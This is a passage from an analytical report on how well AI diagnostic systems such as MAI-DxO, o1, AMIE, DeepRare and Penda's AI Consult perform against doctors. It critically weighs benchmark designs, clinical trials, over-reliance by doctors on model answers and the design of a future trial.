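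Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient who drank hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Used alone, o3 pursued antibiotic poisoning as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO included poisons available in the hospital among the possible causes and started with a question about hand sanitizer. The patient admitted drinking it, a test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. The developers picked this example to show how the system works.

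### Twenty-one generalists without references

The 2025 preprint compared the models with 21 doctors from the US and the UK, who had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the same gatekeeper as the models did. The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, AI or any other online medical source, because they might have found the published cases that way.

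| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 generalists | 19.9% | $2,963 | about $14,900 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 | about $5,600 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | about $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | about $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

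The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the models' figures cover all 304. This doesn't explain the gap, since the models tended to do better on the newest cases than on the full set.

The best of the 21 doctors got 41% right, a lower score than GPT-4o's. If a model were only as good as the median generalist, the chance that 21 randomly chosen generalists would all do worse would be about one in two million, so luck in the choice of doctors can't explain the result. The models were much better than generalists at this task under these conditions.

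However, the conditions put the doctors at a disadvantage. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor puzzled by a real patient can read about the symptoms later, phone a colleague or wait to see how the illness develops. In the study of Google's AMIE described earlier, doctors working without help read the full text of similar cases and could list several diagnoses, and 34% of their lists included the right one. The doctors in this study had to choose which questions to ask and settle on one diagnosis, which probably explains part of the difference between 34% and 20%.

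The benchmark also penalises generalists for considering common explanations first, a habit that usually serves them well. Like other tests built from the journal's cases, it favours rare diseases and includes no healthy patients, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

### The same system against better-equipped doctors

*Science* published the final version of the research, with more demanding comparisons, on October 22, 2026. The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main results.

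| Comparator | Cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists without references | 304 complex published cases | 22% | 83% | 3.8 |
| Doctors with textbooks and web search | The same type of case | 36% | 83% | 2.3 |
| Doctors | US emergency admissions | 47% | 80% | 1.7 |

With textbooks and web search, the doctors scored 36%, 14 points higher than without them. Some may have found the published case by searching, which is why searching was banned in the preprint. If so, 36% overstates how well doctors with references would do on an unpublished case. But the model was trained on a large share of the medical literature, so comparing it with doctors who have no references is unrealistic, and 36% is the fairer figure.

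The gap is narrower still on the emergency cases, where MAI-DxO scored about the same as on the published puzzles but the doctors did much better. Patients admitted through an emergency department are closer to what generalists see at work. MAI-DxO's lead of 33 percentage points is still very large, but it is little more than half its 61-point lead over doctors without references.

Headlines tend to use the largest ratio. The subheading of the Korean report says the system is 3.7 times as accurate as doctors in rare diseases and emergencies, but that figure comes only from comparing it with doctors who worked without references on the complex cases.

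### How much the panel adds to the model

Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the complex cases with only a short, simple prompt. MAI-DxO, the orchestration software that makes the model work as a panel, added about four points. So about 43 points of the 47-point lead over doctors with references came from GPT-5 alone.

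The panel made a bigger difference to cost. GPT-5 alone ordered tests worth about $8,400 per case, and MAI-DxO cut that by about $3,000. The benchmark counts the cost of visits and tests, although the article describes this as the cost of running the AI. Running o3 cost only about 15 cents per case, according to the preprint.

Other models gained more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, rose from 46.4% to almost 69%, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, rose from 72% to almost 87%. But on the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel. The pattern was similar in the preprint, where MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models, but o3's improvement from a single panel was too small to distinguish from chance.

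Oddly, GPT-5.5 alone did worse than the older GPT-5, perhaps because the short prompt suited it less well. In the preprint, this prompt told the model little more than how to ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. A few more sentences, such as an instruction to look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, might have produced some of the same gain without a panel. To measure the panel's own contribution, the researchers would need to compare it with a single model whose prompt they had developed just as carefully.

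The model's own score is more relevant for people who type their symptoms into a chatbot. Courtney, for example, had no panel of simulated doctors and couldn't order tests.

### Specialists and teams

A generalist would not normally be expected to solve such cases alone. TechCrunch made this objection, and both the Korean and the Ukrainian articles repeat it. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and neither took part in the comparison. Nori and colleagues largely agree, and give the example of an undiagnosed cancer, where a primary care doctor forms the first hypotheses and refers the patient to an oncologist for advanced tests. A primary care doctor who did their part perfectly but couldn't name the exact cancer would get no credit on the benchmark.

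The doctors also worked alone, while the most accurate version of MAI-DxO in the preprint combined the work of several panels. If five doctors with references each had an independent 36% chance of solving a case, the chance that at least one would solve it would be 1 − 0.64^5, or 89%. A real team would do worse, because its members would tend to struggle with the same cases and would have to recognise which of them was right. But a team could easily do much better than one doctor.

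Microsoft replies that medical expertise is scarce. Dominic King, who leads its AI health work, told TechCrunch that the growing gap between demand for that expertise and its supply is the biggest problem in healthcare. Most patients see a generalist first, and some wait months for a specialist or never see one. For these patients, the model should be compared with a generalist, because that is the care they would otherwise get.

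This is a good reason to think such a system could help those patients, but it doesn't support the broader claim that AI diagnoses better than the medical profession. Alex and Phoebe Tesoriere had both seen specialists. The benchmark also can't show what would have happened to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

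### Two physicians and 76 emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues, who tested o1-preview on published cases (see the previous section), also ran an experiment on real emergency records. They randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and used the charts of 76 of them. OpenAI's o1 (the full version of o1-preview) and two attending physicians read the same information and listed possible diagnoses for three moments in each patient's visit: triage, the emergency doctor's assessment, and admission to the hospital.

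Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. Without this blinding, a rater who likes or distrusts AI could mark its answers differently, perhaps without noticing.

The o1 model had its clearest advantage at triage, when the record contained the least information. It listed the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By admission, o1 had reached about 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%, so its lead over the better physician was less than three points.

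Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives 67% for the model and 55% for physicians. It is fair to the doctors in using the better of their two scores, but the figures apply only to triage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) mentions all three moments. It also describes a patient with lupus whom the model diagnosed correctly, although the model failed in about a third of all cases at triage.

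At triage, o1's lead was nine patients, 51 compared with 42. The strength of that evidence depends on how often o1 and the physician disagreed. If o1 alone was right in nine cases and the physician alone in none, chance would produce such a one-sided result about 0.4% of the time. If o1 alone was right in 20 cases and the physician alone in 11, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with both possibilities. By the time of admission, o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients.

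These calculations treat the physician as fixed and test whether the result would hold for other patients. With only two physicians, it is harder to tell whether the result would hold for other physicians. If o1 were exactly as good as the median physician of this kind, two randomly chosen physicians would both be worse than o1 a quarter of the time. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, applied to the two physicians' scores of 55.3% and 50.0%, gives a range of 19% to 86% for the average physician's score. The average isn't really that uncertain, because much is known about doctors from other sources, but the two scores alone are weak evidence of it.

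Two physicians read 76 records each, which gave 152 readings at each moment. If 38 physicians had read four records each, the number of readings would have been the same, but their average would have been a much better estimate of how physicians in general perform. The two physicians' results are more useful for checking how difficult the cases were. Each physician found the diagnosis at triage in about half of the patients, so the cases were neither trivial nor hopeless.

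Both physicians practised internal medicine, so the experiment did not compare o1 with emergency doctors, who make such judgments every day. An emergency doctor's first task is often to decide what could kill the patient within hours and whether to admit them, rather than to name the disease. The two physicians also saw only the record, whereas a doctor at a real triage desk can see how ill the patient looks and ask another question. Giving o1 and the physicians the same text makes the comparison fair but limits it to reading records. The abstract, which Medical Brief reproduces, accordingly calls it a comparison of "second opinions".

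### A developer's comparison with primary care doctors

Doctorina, the diagnostic system mentioned earlier that was run twice on 150 cases, is a product for patients. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* compares it with eight doctors in Poland, five specialists and three trainees, in family or internal medicine. The doctors and the software questioned simulated patients in Polish. Doctorina's main diagnosis was right in 82.0% of cases, and the doctors' in 57.0%. The 95% interval for the difference is 17.7 to 32.7 points.

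Doctorina's lead over individual doctors ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 percentage points. Each doctor saw about 30 cases, so the smallest lead amounts to only about two patients. A study that happened to recruit several doctors like the one who came closest would have found only a small lead.

Six of the nine authors work for A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, a company in Cyprus, so the study is in effect the developer's own evaluation. A company with this conflict of interest can influence which cases the study uses, which doctors it recruits and what counts as a right answer. Each of these choices can favour the company's product even if every result is reported accurately.

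The study also tested four general-purpose models without Doctorina's software. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was right in 78.7% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 74.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66.7%, all higher than the doctors' average. The conflict of interest might have affected Doctorina's score, but it probably didn't affect these, because the company had no obvious reason to make its competitors look good. These scores therefore support the claim that current models do better than these doctors on cases like these. They are much weaker support for buying Doctorina, whose lead over Kimi K3 was 3.3 points, with an interval from 4 points behind to 10 ahead. Opus 5 also scored slightly higher than Doctorina on the choice of tests and treatment.

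Using simulated patients could still favour all the models, because doctors get little chance to use their years of practice at questioning real people.

### Doctors who specialise in the disease

The Doctorina paper cites a review of 83 earlier studies that shows how much the doctors' expertise can affect the comparison. Generative AI performed about as well as doctors overall and as well as non-expert doctors, but worse than experts. The reviewers judged 76% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. The studies also tested models older than o1-preview, so the review provides little evidence about whether experts still outperform AI.

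In a more recent study, published in *Nature* in 2026, researchers in Shanghai compared their system, DeepRare, with five specialists who each had more than ten years' experience with rare diseases. DeepRare uses a language model to search the medical literature and databases of rare diseases, then ranks the possible diagnoses and links its reasoning to the sources. It ranked the right disease first in about 64% of cases, and the specialists did so in about 55%.

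The ratio here is about 1.2, compared with 3.8 for MAI-DxO against generalists working without references. The systems and cases also differ, so the specialists' expertise doesn't explain the whole difference. Five doctors are also a small sample. But the result counts against the view that AI beats doctors only when researchers pick the wrong kind of doctor. It also shows that experienced specialists can come fairly close to a system built for their field.

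In a story like Alex's, the alternative to ChatGPT was one more doctor, so even rare-disease specialists are not quite the right comparison. To compare a model with that next doctor directly, a hospital could take patients who arrive undiagnosed after seeing several specialists and give each patient's file to a model before the first appointment. The new specialist would write a differential diagnosis without seeing the model's, and the hospital would follow every patient until a reference standard settled the diagnosis or the search ended. The specialist should record one list from the file alone and another after examining the patient. Comparing the model's list with the first would show whether the model or the specialist reads a record better, and comparing it with the second would show whether the model adds anything to an ordinary appointment.

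## What happens when patients and doctors use the model

Alex's diagnosis depended on what Courtney did as well as on ChatGPT's answer. She mentioned that he wouldn't sit cross-legged, took tethered cord syndrome seriously when ChatGPT suggested it, and booked the neurosurgeon. Most benchmarks leave out these steps because researchers give the model a prepared record and mark its answer themselves. A model can therefore score very well when tested alone but give its users little help.

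### Where a right answer gets lost

A patient finds a diagnosis through a chatbot only if the patient reports the findings that matter, the model names the disease, the patient picks it out from the other suggestions, and a doctor agrees to test for it. The chance of all four happening is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose patients report enough in 70% of conversations, the model names the disease in 95% of those, the patient then singles it out 50% of the time, and a doctor then orders the test 80% of the time. The chance that all four happen is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.80, or about 27%. A model that always named the disease at the second step would raise this only to 28% if the other steps stayed the same. A model could help much more by asking for the missing facts or explaining which suggestion fits best, but testing it on complete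 records doesn't measure that.

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on voice assistants and self-diagnosis, notes that people without medical training can't easily weigh competing diagnoses or judge how reliable an answer is in their own case. They may settle on the disease they already had in mind, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Courtney correctly suspected a structural problem before she opened ChatGPT. A parent with an equally strong but wrong suspicion could have picked a different disease from the same list of suggestions.

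The last step can also rescue a wrong answer, as the tests that revealed Lauren Bannon's thyroid cancer did.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much accuracy is lost when people use a model. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use any source they chose.

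When the models were given the ten scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. These people did no better than the control group on either measure.

In some conversations, participants left out important symptoms. In others, the model named a relevant condition, but the participant didn't include it in the final answer. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model gave them opposite advice.

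These participants were acting as patients, so they had no pain of their own and little reason to keep asking questions. Courtney spent a night at the computer and knew three years of history by heart, so the gap between how the model does alone and how it does with a user may well have been smaller for her. The three models are also old now, and newer ones are better at conversation. But higher scores on complete records don't show that the gap has closed, because Bean and colleagues found that neither those scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how people would do.

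The study measured diagnoses and choices of care in hypothetical cases, so it can't show whether anyone's health would have suffered. It does show that a model's benchmark score can greatly overstate how well its users do.

### Advice on how urgent a problem is

Many people consult a chatbot before deciding whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, cites a KFF poll in which 41% of people who use AI for health information gave this as a major reason for doing so. For them, bad advice about urgency could do more harm than a wrong diagnosis.

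*CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on written cases. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies, and too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

Suppose 10,000 people ask such a tool about their symptoms, and 100 of them have an emergency and 5,000 don't need a doctor. At those rates, the tool would give overly relaxed advice to about 52 of the 100 people with emergencies and send about 3,240 of the 5,000 to a doctor unnecessarily. Bethany Crystal, whom ChatGPT rightly told to get an immediate evaluation, would be one of the other 48 people with emergencies, so her story could be true even if the tool misses about half of all emergencies.

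The real rates may be quite different, because researchers write such cases to be difficult or to cover many diseases. On the MedSafe-Dx benchmark described earlier, the leading models missed fewer than 10% of serious cases. The tests use different patients, models and definitions of a miss. Telling someone with an emergency to see a doctor tomorrow is dangerous, but less so than telling them to stay at home.

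*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the ChatGPT Health test, argues that the way researchers put the questions also affects the failure rate. This is plausible, because a chatbot that must answer at once can't ask whether a patient's chest pain spreads to the arm. *CARE-Bench* suggests that the best reply to a vague complaint may be a question with a brief safety warning. But if the written case already describes a clear emergency, the chatbot doesn't need to ask anything before sending the patient to hospital.

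Some evidence is favourable. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which users of a symptom-assessment platform became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of healthcare. The study looked at users' intentions and the care they then sought, which is closer to real life than marking advice on written cases, but it didn't test whether the platform could find a disease that doctors had missed.

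### Doctors with a model beside them

In the first well-known trial, doctors benefited little from using a model, even though they should be able to use one better than patients can, because they know which findings to report and can judge a list of diseases. In 2024 Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through six written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These scores, like o1-preview's on the unpublished cases, include points for reasoning.

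The researchers prepared the prompt for the test of GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own prompts and had no training in writing them. Part of the 16-point gap may therefore be due to the prompt. But any doctor could have gained most of those points by pasting in the whole case and taking the answer seriously.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists the results of two later trials. Goh's team ran one on how to manage a patient's illness. McDuff and colleagues ran the other on Google's AMIE, in which some doctors used the model and others used search engines and reference works. Chanda, Wies and colleagues published the most recent of the four studies, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, in August 2026.

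| Study | Task | Doctors without the model | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis, 6 written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management, 5 written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis in the top ten, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | Multiple-choice questions on skin disease | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

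The last figure in the table is calculated from counts that Chanda and colleagues report. Doctors with the model did not outscore the model alone in any of the four studies. A doctor who always knew when to trust the model would score higher than either the doctor or the model alone, so these results suggest that doctors did not reliably catch the model's mistakes or use it to correct their own.

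All four studies measured answers on written cases, and none followed a patient.

### Accepting a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues studied why doctors fall short of that ideal. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and textbooks and answers with quotations from its sources. In the study, 46 doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. This gave 736 pairs of decisions, made before and after seeing CORA's answer.

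With CORA, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The net gain of 87 right answers equals the 11.8-point improvement in the table. Thirty-seven of the doctors improved and one got worse.

In 171 decisions the doctor was initially wrong and CORA was right, and the doctor switched to CORA's answer in 110 of them (64%). In 48 decisions the doctor was initially right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them (35%), an error called false reliance. The doctors used some judgement, since they accepted good advice more often than bad, but they still rejected about a third of the good advice.

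The sources made a large difference to both kinds of decision:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Accepted CORA's answer when it was right | Accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

A wrong answer was almost as persuasive as a right one when a source seemed to support it, although no source could really have supported the wrong answers. Chanda and colleagues think a passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof even if it doesn't establish the point in question.

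Because those 23 decisions are a small sample, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since the doctors judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and a doctor who found the answer convincing may have read the sources generously. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign good sources, irrelevant sources or none to both right and wrong answers. The study also had no group that reconsidered their decisions without CORA, so some of the 11.8 points may come from taking a second look.

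CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers but which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but doctors might check it less, and the remaining mistakes might be harder to spot. The number of right answers that doctors abandon might therefore not fall in proportion.

The danger is different for someone like Phoebe Tesoriere, whose doctors had no correct diagnosis to abandon. A persuasive wrong answer from a model could still have put her through months of tests, or ended the search for a diagnosis, as "anxiety" seems to have done.

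### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google first tested AMIE in conversations with actors who played patients. In 159 scenarios, it ranked the right diagnosis first 78% of the time, compared with 66% for primary care doctors, according to the table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. The doctors had to work by text chat, which they weren't used to.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tried AMIE with real patients at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice in Boston. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and their doctor received the conversation before the visit. A physician watched every chat over a video call, ready to stop it. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet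 suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's journal publication in October.

A hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 then saw a doctor. Eight weeks later, three internists who hadn't seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart and decided the final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 56% of cases and listed it among its suggestions (up to seven) in 90%.

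The reference standard is weaker than it looks, because in 52 of the 98 cases no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis. For many of these patients, the final diagnosis was what the doctor at the appointment had thought. That doctor had been sent AMIE's list, which may have influenced the answer against which the researchers marked AMIE. AMIE was indeed somewhat more accurate in the cases without a confirming test, though its accuracy was still high in the other 46.

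Other physicians, who compared the lists without knowing their origin, rated AMIE's about as highly as the doctors' but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read AMIE's chat with the patient, while AMIE had only the chat.

Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate of stops extends to 3.6%. They stepped in three times without stopping the chat, once to rule out a possible emergency.

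The study measured diagnoses, the safety of the conversations and the opinions of patients and doctors. It had no control group and did not compare health outcomes. Each patient had a single new complaint and did not need emergency care, so most were very different from people with a long-unexplained illness.

Google and Included Health, a US healthcare provider, are running a randomised trial that compares Google's AI with standard practice in online care. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the trial in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described it as ongoing in August. The trial could show how the AI affects ordinary online care, but patients like Alex would be rare among its participants.

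Microsoft is also planning a hospital study of MAI-DxO, apparently at Beth Israel Deaconess. EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not measure health outcomes. The hospital study could do so if it follows patients for long enough.

### The Kenyan trial

The largest studies come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, see most of the patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinical officer's notes as they are written. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one means the tool has advice, and a red one means the clinical officer must read a warning before continuing.

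Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That group had about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies error rates of roughly 35% without the tool and 29% with it. All but one of the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

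This study measured errors using notes that the tool had helped to write, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest improvement was a 32% drop in errors in taking the patient's history, which is also where better record-keeping would show most. When the clinics phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

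In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Nigeria write a care plan, then showed them a model's comments and let them revise it. Physicians at the clinics assessed the two plans without knowing which was which, and the evaluation also used laboratory tests, so it did not rely on notes alone.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested Penda's tool, AI Consult, in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They measured a health outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six family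 physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and correctly said it was not statistically significant. The 23% figure doesn't show that the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group.

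The adjustment reverses the direction because the two groups had different mixes of patients from each clinic. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw totals are misleading, so it's right to adjust. But an estimate that depends this much on adjustment, with an interval that includes no effect, is weak evidence of a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

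The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a fall in the treatment failure rate from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment seldom fails in primary care.

AI Consult did improve the physicians' ratings of the notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 74% higher in the AI group. The physicians also checked 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. They judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinical officers fully followed only 19.5% of the advice and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Much of the good advice probably went unused, as in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

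NPR also reports the case of a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow box appeared with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed the defect on any other day.

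The visit took place after the trial had ended, and the trial's outcome measure might have missed such a case. If Njeri had sent the boy home and his cold had cleared up, he could have counted as a treatment success at 14 days with his heart defect still undiscovered. The story is therefore compatible with the trial's lack of a clear benefit, which could mean there are a few diagnoses that matter enormously or almost none.

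A much smaller trial followed mothers for longer. In *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, Gallagher (2026) reported in December on 400 people, some of whom used a chatbot for maternal health. After 12 months, the groups differed by only 0.10 points on a standard anxiety scale and 0.23 on a depression scale, and they had made similar use of emergency departments and postpartum check-ups. The trial measured health outcomes thoroughly but did not test whether the chatbot could diagnose anything.

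### A trial for people without a diagnosis

None of these studies shows whether a patient like Alex, whom many doctors have failed to diagnose, should try an AI model or see one more doctor. The study of 376 unsolved genetic cases had the right kind of patients but no comparison group. A suitable trial would randomly assign such patients to a fresh review by a doctor with a model or by a doctor without one.

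Patients could join after, say, two years of symptoms and three specialists. Each would see a doctor new to the case, who would have the full record and could examine the patient and order tests. Doctors in both groups should have the same training and amount of time, so that extra attention can't explain a better result. Each doctor should stay in one group, because using the model on one patient may change how a doctor thinks about the next. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients for the same reason.

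The main outcome would be a confirmed diagnosis within a year. Experts who don't know which group the patient was in would apply a reference standard that the researchers had set in advance for each type of disease. Neither an improvement in symptoms nor a common gene variant like the one in the MTHFR story would be enough to confirm a diagnosis.

The researchers should also record how long each diagnosis took. Patients who never receive a diagnosis must stay in the analysis, counted as still waiting. If the researchers averaged the times only for patients who were diagnosed, a group that solved a few easy cases quickly would look better than one that also solved hard cases slowly.

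False leads need the same care. A false lead could be any disease that a doctor orders a test or referral for and the patient turns out not to have. Suppose that, per 100 patients, the model group gets 21 diagnoses and 300 false leads, and the other group gets 14 diagnoses and 100 false leads. The model group then has seven more diagnoses and 200 more false leads, or about 29 extra false leads for each extra diagnosis. That may be well worth it if a blood test rules most of them out, but not if they lead to biopsies. The trial should therefore also add up the costs and complications, and count any diagnoses that doctors accepted and later withdrew.

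The trial would not have to be enormous. In the Utrecht study of second opinions, 14% of patients who arrived without a diagnosis received one. If a doctor alone achieves that rate, the usual formula gives these sizes for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement:

| Rate with the model | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 28% | about 130 |
| 21% | about 460 |
| 17% | about 2,300 |

Adjusting for the similarity between patients who see the same doctor would raise these numbers somewhat. They would still be far below 139,000, because new diagnoses in these patients are much more common than treatment failures in a Kenyan clinic.

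A harder problem is that many patients will already have asked a chatbot, and nobody could stop the others from doing so during the trial. If patients in the group without a model bring good suggestions from home, the two groups will become more alike and the model will look less useful than it is. Researchers could at least ask every patient what they had tried and save the conversations. They could also add a third group, whose members use the model by themselves and take the results to their own doctor, as Courtney and Tesoriere did. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that this may work less well than giving the model to a doctor.

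The model would probably become outdated before the trial ended. The doctors could switch to newer versions as they came out, as long as the researchers recorded which version each patient's doctor used. The trial would then test the use of an up-to-date model rather than one particular product.

After a year, patients who still had no diagnosis could have the other kind of review. Some would then get a diagnosis from a doctor using a model after a doctor working alone had failed, as in the anecdotes, and others from a doctor working alone after a doctor using a model had failed. The researchers could count both groups.
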